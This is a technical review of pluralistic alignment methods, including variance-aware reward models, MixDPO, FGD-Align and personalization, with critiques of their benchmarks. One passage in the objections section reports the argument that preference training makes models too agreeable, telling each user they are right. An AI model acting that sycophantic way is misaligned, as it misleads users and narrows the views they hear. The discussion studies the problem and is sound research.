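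### Reward models with a spread

An ordinary reward model represents disagreement with a small score gap, which is also how it represents two responses of nearly equal quality. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean score $r$ and a spread $s$. The probability that someone prefers the first of two responses is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

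where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit large disagreements about very different responses as well as they fit small disagreements about similar ones.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to each response, one for whether its value exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 16% has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

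They trained models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark when a DeepSeek model supplied the threshold labels. An ordinary reward model reached 71.7%, and one with a spread but no threshold labels reached 73.2%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the ordinary model did slightly better, with 59.3% against the new model's 58.2%. The threshold labels gave the new model a stronger model's assessment of every response, which the ordinary model lacked, so the gain may have little to do with representing disagreement.

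A developer can also use the spread as another quality signal, one that penalizes responses people disagree about. Fang and colleagues had a model write several responses to each prompt and tried selecting among them by a low percentile of the predicted score instead of the mean. At the 16th percentile, the score is $r-s$, the mean minus the spread. A response that some people love and others dislike, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, then scores −1, while a bland one with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 scores −0.5 and is selected. Lower percentiles gave better results in the test, but the grader was another reward model that gives each response a single score.

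### MixDPO and the strength of a preference

Two people may prefer the same response, one strongly and one only slightly. DPO treats both alike, because it multiplies every score gap by the same $\beta$. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let $\beta$ vary and learn its distribution from the data. If $\Delta$ is the gap before multiplication, the loss for a comparison is

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

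Since $\beta$ is always positive, it can make a preference stronger or weaker but cannot reverse it. In the 80–20 comparison, the best fit still gives A a probability of 80%, and the tuned model nearly always produces A. With the starting values of the paper's Gamma version, which uses a Gamma distribution for $\beta$, the odds of A would be about 2 million to one, compared with a million to one for DPO at $\beta=0.1$. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement over what quality is.

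The Gamma version also limits the influence of labels that strongly conflict with the model's current ranking. Once the gap between the two is large, the loss grows with the logarithm of the gap, while DPO's loss grows in proportion to it. A rare but considered preference could therefore lose some of its influence before the model has learned the context that explains it.

On PRISM, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO beat a model trained only by imitation 51.1% of the time. MixDPO raised the win rate to 59.6% with a lognormal distribution for $\beta$ and 62.3% with a Gamma distribution. On Anthropic's dataset, the Gamma version won 58.2% of the time, compared with 69.3% for DPO. MixDPO also increased the average margin for the human-preferred response across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. These margins leave out $\beta$, so a method can increase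 them by making the model more confident, without matching more people's preferences. The share of each group's choices that the model predicts correctly would be a better test.

### FGD-Align

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) aims to preserve minority preferences when combining several annotators' judgments. It turns each judgment into a range, so that "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8 with a centre of 0.7, and merges the ranges into one target between 0 and 1. DPO then trains the model towards that target, so a target of 0.7 makes the comparison count 70% for A and 30% for B.

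The merging step works against the paper's aim. It first estimates a consensus, ignoring annotators who are too far from it, and then ranks everyone by closeness to that consensus. With the paper's settings and five annotators, the furthest gets about 4% of the weight instead of an equal share of 20%. If four annotators say that A is clearly better and one says that B is, a plain average gives a target of 0.74, while this method gives about 0.86. A later step gives more weight to criteria on which annotators agree, such as truthfulness or helpfulness.

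Pan and colleagues tested FGD-Align on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 200 MultiPref comparisons with high annotator agreement and 200 with high disagreement. On the high-agreement set, FGD-Align was 90.0% accurate, compared with 79.5% for DPO. On the high-disagreement set, models scored higher the closer their predictions were to 50%. FGD-Align scored 0.921 out of 1, but the untuned model already scored 0.920, and DPO scored 0.900. A prediction of 50% gets full marks even if annotators split 75–25, so the measure rewards uncertainty rather than knowledge of what the minority wants. FGD-Align's responses to contested prompts were also more varied than DPO's, but Pan and colleagues did not check whether they included the dissenting annotators' views.

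### Learning what one person wants

A model can also infer a user's preferences from a few earlier choices. Suppose 20% of people like short answers, 80% like long ones, and everyone picks the response they like less 10% of the time. If a new user chooses the short response once, the probability that they belong to the minority rises from 20% to 69%. A second short choice raises it to 95%. The model can then give that user short answers without changing anyone else's.

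This could make quality filters much less harmful. Suppose a filter removed most of the minority's labels, and the model estimated that only 2% of people like short answers. If a user then chose the short answer twice, the estimated probability that this user likes short answers would rise to 62%, and a third such choice would raise it to 94%. Because of the filter, those users would have to give one more example. But if the filter removed all the minority's labels and the model assigned the preference zero probability, no number of examples would help.

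Real preferences are harder to infer, because a liking for short answers is weak evidence of someone's views on religion or punishment. The methods in Wu and Bodhwani's survey either summarize a person's judgments in words or infer hidden components from many people's choices, much as MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component can predict choices well without matching any stable value or real community, so they recommend checking whether it reappears in new samples and helps with new questions.

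Researchers disagree about whether personalization counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a kind of steering, while Wu and Bodhwani consider it a separate but related field, because predicting one user's choices doesn't show that a model represents the disagreement in a population. The difference matters to minorities because a personalized model may serve its existing users well and still be of no use to people whose choices it has no data on.

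### Careless labels still need removing

A model that matches the distribution of labels also reproduces the errors in them. In the earlier example, a 10% minority prefers B, but random errors raise B's share of the labels to 20%, so a perfectly matched model would give B twice as often as it should. Ordinary tuning at a low $\beta$ hides this problem because it suppresses the errors along with the minority preference. A developer who moves to distributional training therefore has more reason to find careless annotators.

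The choice of quality signal also matters more, since filtering by loss or agreement would remove the minority labels that the model is supposed to learn. Correcting the shares with the error rate from repeated questions avoids this. The correction also suits GDPO, which accepts any target shares the developer supplies.

For Overton pluralism, the filter is the rule that decides which views are reasonable. Suppose 20 of 200 annotators click at random among five views, one of which nobody holds. That view gets about four labels, or 2%. Requiring 5% support would exclude it, but would also exclude a view that 3% of people sincerely hold. Asking the few people who chose a view to explain it would distinguish sincere support from random clicks better than raising the threshold would.

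Judge models are a risky substitute for such checks. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models write balanced answers to contested questions but take definite positions when they judge other answers. For example, as judges they favoured watching sports on television for its convenience and vegetarianism for its health and environmental benefits. A developer who used such a judge to clean a pluralistic model's training data could remove one side of these questions.

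Some pluralistic systems also reintroduce weights at the end. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, combines a main model with several others that each represent a community, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views by itself. When a system mixes the predictions of several models, someone has to set each model's share. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective has an equal share, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody's views have changed.

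### Objections and replies

Steering a model by group can lead it to stereotype. A model told that a user is Chilean may exaggerate whatever its training data associates with Chile, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories hide differences among the people they describe. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the model judgments from the group instead of a label, and by testing whether it invents differences on questions where groups hold similar views. Users can also state the values they care about instead of their nationality. None of these measures fully protects people who disagree with most of their group.

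Another worry is that a model that learns what people believe will keep telling them they are right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that preference training already makes models too agreeable, so a system can be pluralistic across a population while each user hears only one view. This objection is convincing for political and moral questions, especially when the model infers the user's position without being asked to, but weak for preferences such as answer length or reading level. A developer could personalize those and still show the range of reasonable views on contested questions, which would combine steering with Overton pluralism.

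GDPO needs only the share of people who hold each opinion, but inferring individual preferences requires several choices linked to the same person, and many public datasets don't record who chose what. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per annotator, a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of people and how common they are. Collecting linked choices reduces privacy, however, because someone's choices on political questions may reveal their politics even without a name.

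Many of the tests also rely on simulated preferences or artificial judges. GPT-3.5 wrote GDPO's opinion responses, language models supplied the threshold labels for the variance-aware reward models, and four language models annotated one of FGD-Align's three datasets. Such tests are reasonable for checking whether a method can learn a known distribution, but they don't show that people who hold a minority view would recognize it in the model's answers. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that a plausible synthetic persona is not a survey respondent, and that generating many personas doesn't reveal how common each one is.

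### Which claims have evidence behind them

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found that 29 pursued one of the three forms and measured success against a defined group of real people. Some of the 29 tested more than one combination of form and group, so there are 38 entries in total.

| Form | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
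| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The counts help to sort the claims, but they show where researchers have looked rather than how well the methods work, and no second coder checked the entries. Researchers have tested against human data whether models can match a country's answers or follow a demographic group's views, and GDPO's results support a modest version of the first claim. A good match for a country is not evidence of a good match for its minorities, and matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model understands their reasons.

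No study in the table checks whether a model's list of reasonable views includes those that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable, though this is the claim that would matter most to a small minority using a general-purpose assistant. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark built by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group finds defensible. Developers could also use it to test a quality filter by training one model with the filter and one without, then counting how many of each group's views appear only in the unfiltered model's list.
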